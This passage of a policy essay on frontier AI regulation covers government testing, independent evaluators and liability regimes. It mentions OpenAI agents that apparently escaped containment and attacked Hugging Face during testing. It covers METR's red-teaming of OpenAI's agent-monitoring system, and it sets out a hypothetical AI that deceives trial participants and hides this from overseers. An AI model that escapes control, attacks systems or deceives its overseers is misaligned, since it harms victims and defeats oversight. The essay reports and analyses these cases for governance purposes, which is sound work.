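A government test is much harder for a developer to distort than a report, because officials choose the questions and see the failures. CAISI already runs such tests. When it took its present name, the Commerce Department called it industry's "primary point of contact" for testing and joint research, according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The EU has the power to evaluate models before release, as Stan reported in August, though lawyers dispute how far the AI Act reaches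 into a company's internal testing.

Other regulators can use the results only if they can see them. In June 2026, Republican senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cited reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. A press release from the Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), called for publication to resume. CAISI has posted an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model released that month, so it hasn't stopped publishing altogether. But if it keeps its results on American models private, a California official reviewing a developer's claims won't know whether federal testers reached a different conclusion.

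Tests before release also come too late for some dangers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing the models behind them. A government test of the finished product would have shown officials what the model could do, but little about how well OpenAI had contained it during development. Somebody has to examine the company to assess that containment.

### What outsiders found inside OpenAI

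METR, the nonprofit evaluator, did so twice in the summer of 2026. For the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI originally planned to give the investigators only two days. According to a passage from the full report quoted in a LessWrong discussion, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, OpenAI invited them back twice because the data behind their earlier drafts had limitations. OpenAI deserves some credit for that, but the investigators needed an invitation each time, and a less cooperative company could have left them with the incomplete data.

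The other exercise went deeper. From 21 July to 11 August, one person from METR and one from Redwood stress-tested the system OpenAI uses to watch its own agents for misbehaviour. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes unusually good access, which included internal code, the monitor's settings, internal documents and interviews with about a dozen researchers and engineers. The two testers gave OpenAI a 61-page report.

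METR found several gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring system, which the company then addressed. OpenAI says it has fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR hasn't evaluated the fixes (Collins 2026, *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*). The review is good evidence that outsiders with deep access can find problems that a capable, well-funded company has missed, but weaker evidence that the problems are gone. A regulator could require the same reviewers to check the fixes.

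The review also shows that what outsiders can examine depends on the kind of access they have. A tester who could only query a finished model could not have examined most of what Rein and Kaufman saw. The European code guarantees outside evaluators access closer to that tester's, at least after release, and an auditor in Illinois will mainly check whether the company followed its plan. Neither arrangement clearly covers searching for unknown weaknesses in a company's internal monitoring.

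### How an evaluator becomes lenient

OpenAI could have refused both reviews. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission has a reason not to offend the developer, and a stronger reason if it also depends on the developer's money.

Suppose, using invented figures, that one evaluator objects to a quarter of the models it tests and another to one in twenty. Each objection delays a release, which costs the developer $50 million. The expected cost of delays is then $12.5 million per model with the strict evaluator and $2.5 million with the lenient one. The developer could pay the lenient evaluator almost $10 million more per test and still save money. Other evaluators would notice which firm was winning contracts and might become more lenient themselves, perhaps without anyone deciding to.

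Developers have some reason to prefer a strict evaluator, because its approval is more convincing to customers and officials. OpenAI also allowed METR to publish findings that embarrassed the company, which is evidence against the most pessimistic view of independent evaluators. But the public can't tell how many reviews developers refuse or never repeat.

A nonprofit evaluator can rely on donations instead of fees, but it still needs access to developers' models. A developer can effectively punish an evaluator by withdrawing that access, even if it gives a polite reason such as a busy release schedule. An evaluator without access to the newest models soon falls behind, because its methods come from testing older ones.

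People also move between these organisations. One author of *Trust but Verify* has joined Anthropic, and Singer and colleagues list an adviser who has joined OpenAI. The EU AI Office has recruited from Google and the UK AI Security Institute, according to Transformer. These moves aren't evidence of misconduct, and they are one of the few ways for a government to learn how frontier developers work. But an official who hopes to work for a company may be reluctant to reject its safety case. A long waiting period between jobs would reduce that risk, but it would also put off some of the candidates the AI Office has struggled to recruit.

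### Licences, assignments and a right to enter

One proposed solution is to license evaluators. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that no independent private market for checking developers exists yet, and wants the government to do the checking at first. The government would later hand over some of the work to private firms it had approved, but would always keep the power to act if they failed.

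Licensing discourages evaluators from being lenient because they could lose their licenses. This works only if somebody notices the leniency, so the agency would have to repeat some of the tests itself. It would still need experts, though fewer than if it did all the testing. Starting with the government also has an awkward drawback in the United States, where the obvious agency for the job is CAISI.

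Having the government assign evaluators deals more directly with the problem of developers choosing their own. An agency could charge every developer a fee and use the money to pay an evaluator it picks from a list of licensed firms. In the invented example, the lenient firm would then win no extra work by saving the developer $10 million. The agency would have to match evaluators to models by expertise, because a firm that is excellent at testing a model's hacking ability may know nothing about viruses. Because so few people are qualified, it might also have to choose between an expert who once worked for the developer and an outsider who doesn't understand the system.

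A legal right of access protects evaluators from being denied further access after a critical report. The EU already has a similar right for the AI Office's own evaluations, where it can appoint experts from its scientific panel and fine a developer that refuses them access. A right of access has to cover data and staff as well as the model. With a right to more data, METR would not have had to wait for invitations in the Hugging Face investigation.

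Developers have legitimate worries about giving outsiders access. Every additional person who can see the source code or an unreleased model could leak it, and a small evaluator may have weaker security than the company it inspects. A detailed account of a weakness can also help an attacker before the company has fixed it. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion wondered whether OpenAI had limited METR's access to protect research secrets about the model most responsible for the incident. This is speculation, but the commenter noted that OpenAI had restricted access to that model even among its own employees.

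METR's investigation of OpenAI suggests a workable compromise. The investigators worked on the company's premises and OpenAI could redact their report, but METR stated publicly that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it had noted otherwise. Readers have to trust METR on this, which is better than having to trust the company under investigation. A law could also let an official with security clearance read the full report and settle disputes about redactions, so that a developer couldn't hide embarrassing findings by calling them sensitive.

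### Which duty asks the most of officials

Prescribed practices demand the most from officials before the rules take effect, because someone has to find the right test or safeguard. Nobody yet knows how to do that for several dangers. Checking compliance is comparatively easy, at least if the developer doesn't game the test. Officials face the harder work again each time a rule needs revising.

A broad duty is quick to write, but enforcing it before any harm has occurred demands more of officials than enforcing any other kind of obligation. They have to understand both the science and what each company is doing, and keep up as models change. If they wait until after a disaster, they will have fewer cases and clearer evidence of what went wrong, but the duty will have failed at its main purpose, which is to prevent harm.

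In the METR review, two people took three weeks to examine one safeguard at one company. At that rate, examining ten safeguards at each of ten companies once a year would take roughly 600 person-weeks, or about 13 people working 46 weeks each. This leaves out enforcement, follow-up visits and legal disputes, so the real number might be several times higher. A body the size of the AI Office could still manage that. Finding enough people as skilled as the two reviewers and getting them the same access would be harder.

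Officials may need less expertise to enforce a management-based duty like California's, because they mostly compare a developer's conduct with its own plan. But if the law sets a minimum standard for the plan, as the European code does for its signatories, they need nearly as much expertise as they would under a broad duty. EU officials may not have to design the remedy for a systemic risk, because a developer can offer its own and the Commission can make the offer binding, but they still have to judge whether the remedy would work.

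California may soon need that expertise. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules, including the "kill switch" he had rejected in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). If the state sets its own baseline for developers' plans, as Newsom proposed two months later, it will need reviewers who can recognise an inadequate plan. The EU AI Office opened in 2024 and is still recruiting, so California would be wise to start hiring before it finishes writing the rules.

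## Can liability after harm replace rules made in advance?

Liability appeals to governments that can't find enough experts, because nobody has to inspect a developer before something goes wrong. The developer chooses its own precautions and pays if its model harms someone. Strict liability enforces an outcome duty this way, while negligence liability enforces a duty of care.

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that making creators liable for what they build is the best guarantee of safety, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. But Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, writes that few precedents establish how careful developers have to be, or who pays when a customer's instructions contributed to the harm.

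### What a victim has to prove

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers and wipes its patient records. In any lawsuit against the developer, the hospital has to prove that it suffered harm and that the model caused the harm. The kind of liability determines what else the hospital has to prove.

| Kind of liability | What else the hospital has to prove | The developer's main defence |
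|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer failed to take reasonable care, and this failure caused the loss | It took the precautions a reasonable developer would have taken |
| Product liability | The model is a product and had a defect, such as an unsafe design or a missing warning | It sold no product, or the product had no defect |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | The activity was abnormally dangerous | The activity was not that dangerous; care is no defence |

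Product liability falls between negligence and strict liability, and some states apply it more strictly than others. If a court asks whether the developer could reasonably have chosen a safer design, the case is much like a negligence case. If the court asks only whether the product was as safe as consumers expect, the case is closer to strict liability.

The usual examples of strict liability are blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that frontier AI belongs in the same category. But van der Merwe and colleagues point out that American courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities and typically don't apply strict liability to a dangerous object after its maker has sold it. Strict liability for released models would probably need a statute.

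Some victims would lose their case even if the developer had been careless. If the agent had instead tricked the hospital into paying a false invoice, the loss would be purely financial, and negligence law covers such losses only in narrow circumstances. A human who did the same would be guilty of fraud. Ramakrishnan wants courts to close this gap by requiring developers to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or intentional wrong if a person did it. Ramakrishnan would also let a victim reach a jury by showing that the model had plainly malfunctioned, without other evidence of carelessness.

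### When the damage exceeds what the company owns

A company can't pay more than it has. If a disaster costs ten times the company's assets, the company faces a tenth of the cost and other people bear the rest.

In the earlier example, an epidemic would do $100 billion of damage and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, so the expected loss is $100 million a year. A developer with $10 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $10 million a year. The monitoring system costs $30 million a year and halves the risk. This prevents $50 million a year in expected damage but saves the developer only $5 million, so a developer that cared only about money would not install it.

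Ramakrishnan gives an example with several levels of precaution, in which a company with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The last two columns show what the company would expect to pay under strict liability.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected damage | Company's expected payout | Company's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
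| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, since it costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected damage. But the company would choose the basic programme, because that minimises its own total cost.

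Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives such a company better incentives, because taking care can save it from liability altogether. The figures support this if courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care. The company then pays $50 million and has no liability, while the basic programme would cost it $60 million in total. But if courts require the comprehensive programme, avoiding liability costs $200 million, so the company chooses the basic programme again. A stricter standard of care can therefore lead a company to take less care if it couldn't pay for the disaster anyway.

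The example assumes that courts judge perfectly and that managers care only about money. Real managers also fear disgrace and prison, and some care about the victims. Still, it would be unwise to rely on liability, because the threat gets weaker relative to the harm as the disaster gets larger.

### Charging for near misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, accepts that nobody can collect damages after a large enough catastrophe. The proposed solution is to collect earlier, when a smaller accident reveals that the developer had been running a catastrophic risk. It works in four steps:

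1. The developer is strictly liable for the harm its model causes.
2. When a model causes harm that the developer can afford to pay for, the court asks whether deploying the model also risked a catastrophe too large for anyone to insure.
3. The jury estimates the probability of that catastrophe and the average damage it would do, and multiplies the two.
4. The developer pays the result as punitive damages, on top of compensation for the actual harm.

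In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking a risky drug and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The jury decides that deploying the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected damage is

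0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion,

so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000. The developer pays about 200 times the harm it actually did.

The example leaves out how likely the near miss was. If a deployment this dangerous causes a visible accident only one time in ten, the developer's expected punitive damages are $200 million, while the expected harm to everyone else is $2 billion. The court would have to award $20 billion to make up the difference, and the developer might be unable to pay that either.

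Existing law is another obstacle, because American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness and are reluctant to award a high multiple of the actual harm. Weil thinks state courts could change these rules themselves, and legislatures certainly could.

A harder problem is estimating a probability such as the 0.2%. Weil's plan is meant for incidents like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. If a jury had to estimate the probability that the same carelessness would cause a $1 trillion disaster, experts could disagree in good faith by a factor of 100. The punitive damages would be $10 million at a probability of 1 in 100,000 and $1 billion at 1 in 1,000.

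Weil replies that regulators also have to estimate the risk, at least implicitly, and that a jury knows more because it has seen how the system failed. Both points are true, but a regulator can often manage with a much rougher estimate. It only needs to know whether the yearly risk is above about 1 in 1,700 to decide whether the $30 million monitoring system is worthwhile. If the real risk is 1 in 100 and the regulator guesses 1 in 1,000, it still makes the right decision. A jury that makes the same mistake awards a tenth of the proper sum.

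The plan also relies on smaller accidents happening first, as Weil acknowledges. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil concedes that companies might learn to prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the catastrophic risk. A developer could, for example, train its agents to behave well in clinical trials without removing their tendency to deceive. Weil would therefore award higher damages for accidents whose prevention would also reduce the catastrophic risk, but courts would struggle to identify them.

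### The case for negligence

Van der Merwe and colleagues would rely mainly on regulation, with liability as a supplement. They value liability partly because courts can judge each case on its merits while regulators are still writing rules, and because companies would find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. They leave open the best mix of negligence and strict liability, but Ramakrishnan, one of the three, has since defended negligence as the main basis. Both articles raise the concern that under strict liability, a developer may hold back a useful model because it pays for all the harm but doesn't receive all the benefit.

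Weil would use subsidies to reward those benefits directly and still make the developer pay for the harm. Strict liability is easier for courts to apply, because they don't have to decide what reasonable care means in a field without settled practices. Weil thinks it also gives developers a reason to invent new precautions, whereas negligence requires only established ones.

A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would impose strict liability because victims may never be able to prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the companies.

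In July 2026 Weil added that negligence fails when a model behaves in ways that current science can't predict or prevent, because a court can't name any precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing such a model can itself be careless. In an English case about a cricket ball that hit a passer-by, one judge wrote that people shouldn't play cricket on a ground if they can't do so without substantial risk. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had defended a lawsuit by arguing that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions.

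Ramakrishnan is probably right about flagrant cases, such as an agent that steals. Cases are more difficult when most experts thought the release was reasonable and were wrong. Under a negligence rule, the developer probably wouldn't have to pay, and the victims would get nothing. Whether that is fair is partly a moral question, which economic arguments about incentives don't settle.

Negligence cases can also reveal information, because victims have to find out what the company did. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after talking to ChatGPT, allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety evaluation into a week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google product. They would have less need to investigate under strict liability, although the prospect of punitive damages would still give them a reason. Such information is especially useful because the science is young and officials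 see little of what developers do.

### Lost causes and slow courts

Every kind of liability requires proof of cause. If a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never find out that AI was involved, let alone which model. Even if the victim learns that AI was involved, the criminal might equally well have used any of three similar models. The chance that a particular developer's model was used is then only 33%. Victims usually have to show that a developer more likely than not caused the harm, so this victim would lose against all three unless the court relaxed that standard.

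This can reward risky choices. A company that runs its model on its own servers can keep logs that help identify which model an attacker used. If it publishes the weights, attackers can run the model without leaving the company any record. Ramakrishnan points out that the harder a model's role is to prove, the less its developer has to fear from a lawsuit. Unlike strict liability, negligence offsets some of this advantage, because publishing a dangerous model without good reason counts against the developer.

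When a person misuses a model, several companies may have contributed. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) lists the model's developer, the cloud provider, the business that customised the agent and the user who gave it a task. A terrorist is unlikely to be able to pay $100 billion in damages, so victims would seek compensation from the companies. The developer may have used contracts to shift its share of the liability to smaller firms that can't test or fix the model. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would void such contracts.

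Courts are also slow. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a final judgment can take years or even decades, and most viable claims settle before that. Leading models come out every couple of months, so by the time a court decides what care a developer owed, nobody may still be using the model. Weil replies that developers respond to the liability they expect, so a legislature can set clear rules in advance without waiting for judges. That would settle which kind of liability applies, but it wouldn't tell developers what a jury will consider careful, which is a further reason for Weil to prefer strict liability.

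### What compulsory insurance would add

Insurance is the most promising solution when companies can't pay for the harm they cause. Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models. He still advocated this in a February 2026 talk listed in Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). Developers would pay for the risk through their premiums from the day of release, before any lawsuit.

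An insurer would also give a second opinion on how dangerous a model is. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that liability deters the wrong companies. If five developers have equally dangerous models, the one that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to release. An insurer with its own money at stake would have a reason to correct that mistake.

But in the epidemic example, the developer's assets and insurance together would need to reach $60 billion before the $30 million monitoring system paid for itself, even if the insurer adjusted its premiums perfectly. Insurers normally cap payouts and have no history of AI catastrophes on which to base a price. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that insurers may not monitor their customers as closely as people hope.

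The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the liability of American nuclear operators, requiring them to insure themselves up to a limit and leaving the public to bear most of the risk beyond it. Weil rejects such a cap for AI, arguing that it does less harm in nuclear power because regulators know how to make a plant safe. Nobody knows how to do that for an arbitrarily capable model, so in Weil's view developers should bear the cost of the worst outcomes.

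Under Weil's plan, a developer that can't find an insurer or raise enough capital can't deploy its model. Weil admits that this is partly regulation in advance, and would also accept some direct rules for open models and for security against foreign governments. So even liability's leading advocate doesn't think it can replace all advance rules. It could replace many of them for accidents whose damages a company can afford to pay. But when the risk is a catastrophe, somebody has to check the developer before release, and creating an agency to do that may be easier than relying on insurers.

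### What Europe kept and what Congress has proposed

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a company's fault caused what the AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

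The EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove that the company was careless. Courts will presume a defect if the company disobeys a court order to disclose evidence, or if it has broken a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage.

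The directive also has a development-risk defence, which frees a company from liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This could be important for frontier AI because the defence covers failures that science can't yet predict, which are much the same ones that led Weil to prefer strict liability. The defence gets harder to use as research advances, somewhat like the "state of the art" in the European code. If a company still controls its model after release, knowledge gained later counts too.

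Only individuals can claim under the directive, and it doesn't cover damage to property they use exclusively for work. Hugging Face couldn't have claimed after the July attack, both because it is a company and because OpenAI hadn't put the experimental models on the market. Ramakrishnan objects that American product liability would likewise miss many harms from internal use, stolen weights and open releases.

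In the United States, senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, which would classify AI systems as products (Senator Josh Hawley's office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025)). *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable*, from the advocacy group Center for Humane Technology, supports the bill. Victims, state attorneys general and the federal attorney general could sue under it, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Its sponsors present it as product liability, but its rule on design is close to negligence, because it depends on whether the developer "failed to exercise reasonable care" (text on congress.wiki).

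Hawley returned to the subject in autumn 2026, which put him at odds with the White House and much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). His bill with Senator Chris Murphy would make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Days later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Stanciuc reports that the CLAIM Act would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

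| Measure | When the developer pays | Main supporters | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Liability Directive | When it was at fault, with easier proof | European Commission | Withdrawn |
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | When a defective product harms a person | EU institutions | Covers products marketed after 9 December |
| AI LEAD Act | For careless design, missing warnings, broken warranties and dangerous defects | Durbin, Hawley, Center for Humane Technology | Bill |
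| Hawley–Murphy bill | When it fails to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking ability | Hawley, Murphy | Bill |
| CLAIM Act | When its agents cause harm, even if it was careful | Trahan | Draft |

The American bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless it passes them first. Democrats are preparing liability proposals for the next Congress, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

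### Chatbots as products in court

In 2025 a Florida court became the first to rule on whether product liability can apply to a model like Character Technologies' chatbot. It allowed Megan Garcia's product claim against the company over her son's death to proceed, as UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* recounts. According to slides from George Mason University (2026), the main lesson is that a chatbot may count as a product, not merely as a service or a form of expression.

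The ruling shows little about care because, at that stage, a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a claim. The company settled this case and four related ones in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective or its maker was careless. Ramakrishnan reported in 2026 that no state court had clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service.

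In its defence in the Raine case, OpenAI said that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including with "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health", and that the model had passed. If a jury hears such a case, it will have to decide whether the test measured the danger. Researchers often can't establish that their own benchmarks measure what they are meant to.

### How a safe harbour turns a minimum into a maximum

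Rules made in advance also affect lawsuits after harm. If a developer breaks a safety law meant to prevent the harm that occurred, courts often treat the breach as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Following the law helps the developer's defence but doesn't normally guarantee that the developer will win.

Under California's SB 53, a developer that makes a clear promise is in more legal danger than one that makes a vague promise. If a developer promises not to release a model above a 10% limit and then releases one at 12%, it has broken the statute and given any victim good evidence of negligence. A rival that promised only to take the results into account could release the same model without breaking the statute or providing that evidence, though a victim could still argue that such a vague plan was itself careless.

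A safe harbour goes further and protects a developer from some liability if it followed a stated practice. Suppose the law requires a set of tests, and a developer that has run them is considering the $30 million monitoring system. The developer is rich enough to pay for any harm, so without a safe harbour the system saves it $50 million a year in expected damages, and it buys the system. If the safe harbour completely protects anyone who runs the tests, the system saves the developer nothing in damages, and the developer has no financial reason to buy it. The tests were meant to be a minimum, but liability no longer gives the developer a reason to do more. Van der Merwe and colleagues fear that this would freeze safety practices while the science is still young.

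Supporters of immunity also have a good argument, which is that developers may avoid looking for dangers because the records could be used against them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) explains that immunity can, in principle, encourage developers to be open. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that private bodies supervised by government certify developers that volunteer, and that certified developers be protected from claims over customers' misuse. Certifiers could raise their standards faster than a legislature could. But the protection would cover the bioweapon case, since that is misuse by a customer, and certifiers that compete for developers' business have a reason to be lenient.

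An early version of California's SB 813 would have helped certified developers defend against lawsuits over injury and property damage. In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a narrower federal shield, which PYMNTS describes as limited to AI that licensed professionals use. This narrower shield is easier to justify because a doctor or lawyer can check the AI's output and remains answerable for it. California has moved in the opposite direction with AB 316, which stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own.

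A legislature that wants a safe harbour could limit its harmful effects by protecting a developer only against claims that it should have run different tests. The developer would still be liable if it found a danger and ignored it, or if it knew the required tests had stopped working. It could then investigate without worrying that a court would later prefer another method, and would still have a reason to buy the monitoring system if its own results showed it was needed.

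## How do the bills before the US Congress divide the work?

A federal law could set nationwide duties for frontier developers and stop states from requiring more. Members of Congress argued throughout 2026 about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

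The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. It has six sponsors, three from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan proposed revisions on 19 November, so parts of the July text described here may change. On the same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act.

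In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiated over a duty of care in September, but the talks stalled. They had published no text when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised what Reuters had learned from aides and others close to the talks.

| | FRONTIER Act (bill text, July) | Senate talks (press report, September) | SAFE AI Act (sponsors' announcement, November) |
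|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an outcome duty? | A benchmark that evaluators apply, with no express duty to meet it | A duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks | None announced |
| Who writes the detailed requirements? | Developers, above minimums set by the Commerce Department | Not reported | Not announced |
| Who tests? | Developers, with licensed evaluators checking the largest | In dispute | Outside reviewers would check developers' work |
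| Who can block a model? | The commerce secretary, for an "imminent catastrophic risk" | The government, subject to challenge in court | The government, in a serious and immediate danger |
| Can the standards change? | Yes, but the compute threshold can only rise | Not reported | Yes, by a method not yet announced |
| What happens to state law? | Loses force on transparency, outside audits and incident reports | Federal law would override state AI laws | States could go further |

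### A benchmark without a duty to meet it

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and adds duties as developers get bigger.

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Duties added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | A public report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue over $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | A frontier AI framework; a yearly audit of whether the developer follows it |
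| Very large | Revenue over $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed evaluator, with a report at least every six months |

Counting AI spending makes sense because it reflects a laboratory's ambitions better than sales do. But a developer has to pass both the spending and sales figures to move up a level, so a laboratory that had spent $20 billion on AI and sold almost nothing would still have only the duties in the top row.

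The framework duty closely follows California's, except that a new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. If those requirements included a measurable limit for each danger, a developer could no longer comply just by promising to "take the results of biological testing into account". The bill also makes any loss of control over a frontier model a reportable incident, even if no one is hurt, so developers would have to report escapes like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face if the model was over the compute threshold.

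An evaluator would judge whether very large developers' plans, and the safeguards behind them, were good enough, which is a harder test than whether the developers had followed the plans. To pass, a model's anticipated benefits would have to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

This test is odd beside the Hand formula because it considers whether the model as a whole is worth having, not whether the next precaution is worth its cost. Take the earlier $100 billion epidemic, with a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 and so an expected loss of $100 million a year. Suppose the model that could help start it also brings benefits worth $10 billion a year (an invented figure). The model passes easily, even if the developer refuses to buy the $30 million monitoring system that the Hand formula would require. On these numbers, it would keep passing until the yearly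 probability of the epidemic approached 1 in 10.

The benchmark can also be stricter than a duty of care. If a model of little use still carried a serious danger after its developer had taken every affordable precaution, a jury might find that the developer had been careful enough, but the model would sensibly fail the benchmark. The problem is that a very useful model could pass despite carrying an enormous risk. Congress could fix this by also requiring developers to take any precaution whose cost is reasonable for the risk it removes.

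The consequences of failing are also unclear. When an evaluator recommends a correction, the developer has 14 days to explain what it has done or intends to do. The evaluator then has seven days to say whether that is adequate, and the developer must report to the government by the thirtieth day. A developer that denied the evaluator access or misrepresented its response could pay up to $1 million for each day of the violation. But the bill sets no express penalty for a developer that says it won't follow the recommendation and then releases the model. The under secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, which might close the gap. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in a statement from Rocco, complains that the bill leaves developers to decide whether to release models that pose a serious threat.

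The bill handles the immaturity of testing rather well. It requires each evaluator to propose its own methods when it applies for a licence and to explain how it will keep them up to date, and it names no benchmark itself. The under secretary must revoke the licence if technology has made those methods obsolete. Better tests could therefore replace worse ones without a new law or regulation, somewhat as they do under Europe's "state of the art". Evaluators would also have a reason to raise concerns, because they could lose their licences if a model they had approved turned out to fall short. But nobody could sue them over a catastrophe, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

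### Turning a broad standard into a specific order

The bill would give the commerce secretary one strong power, to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An evaluator that found such a risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours.

The order can depend on whether particular safeguards are in place, rather than ban the model outright, and it must describe any correction that would end the danger. This allows the secretary to respond to dangers and require safeguards that legislators didn't foresee when they wrote the law. For example, if an evaluator discovered a prompt that gets a model to coach novices through growing a virus, the secretary could forbid the developer to let the model answer laboratory questions from unverified customers until the developer had installed a monitoring system and shown that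 it caught the prompt.

A power to order specific corrections therefore lets officials make a broad standard precise case by case, after they have seen the evidence. The secretary would have to publish each final order and the reasons for it, except for sensitive details, so the orders could also guide other developers. Unlike most court rulings on reasonable care, such orders could come before anyone was harmed.

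A power only to block a model is much blunter than a power to order changes to its safeguards. An official who thinks a safeguard is mediocre might readily order the developer to replace it, but will hesitate to shut down a product with millions of users, and will probably do nothing if that is the only option.

The FRONTIER Act allows binding orders only in emergencies. For ordinary weaknesses, it provides only for a recommendation from the evaluator. The European Commission can order corrective measures without declaring an emergency, which is closer to what Schuett and colleagues had in mind. Congress could come close to that approach by letting the under secretary turn an evaluator's recommendation into a binding order after hearing the developer's objections.

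The bill leaves room for argument about how rare the emergencies would be. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does. Read literally, this definition covers a present risk of a disaster that is years away. A secretary could use that reading against almost any model with serious hacking abilities. A court might well insist on the ordinary meaning of "imminent" instead, and the drafters would do better to settle the question themselves.

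Developers have good reason to worry about such a power, since an administration could use it to punish a company it disliked. The bill offers these protections:

- A provisional order lapses within 45 days. The developer can demand a hearing, where the secretary has to show that the evidence supports the order.
- A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by finding that the danger still exists.
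- The secretary has to send every order to Congress within three days.
- No other federal official, including the president, may restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

The last protection would prevent a repeat of June's improvised restrictions if the administration cited this danger as its reason, but it might not stop an official who cited a different one. Judicial review is the weakest protection. Until the secretary issued a final order, courts could review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. At the current pace of releases, a 45-day suspension could last for most of the time that a model is among the most advanced. A developer that ignored an order could have to pay up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

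### What preemption would leave in place

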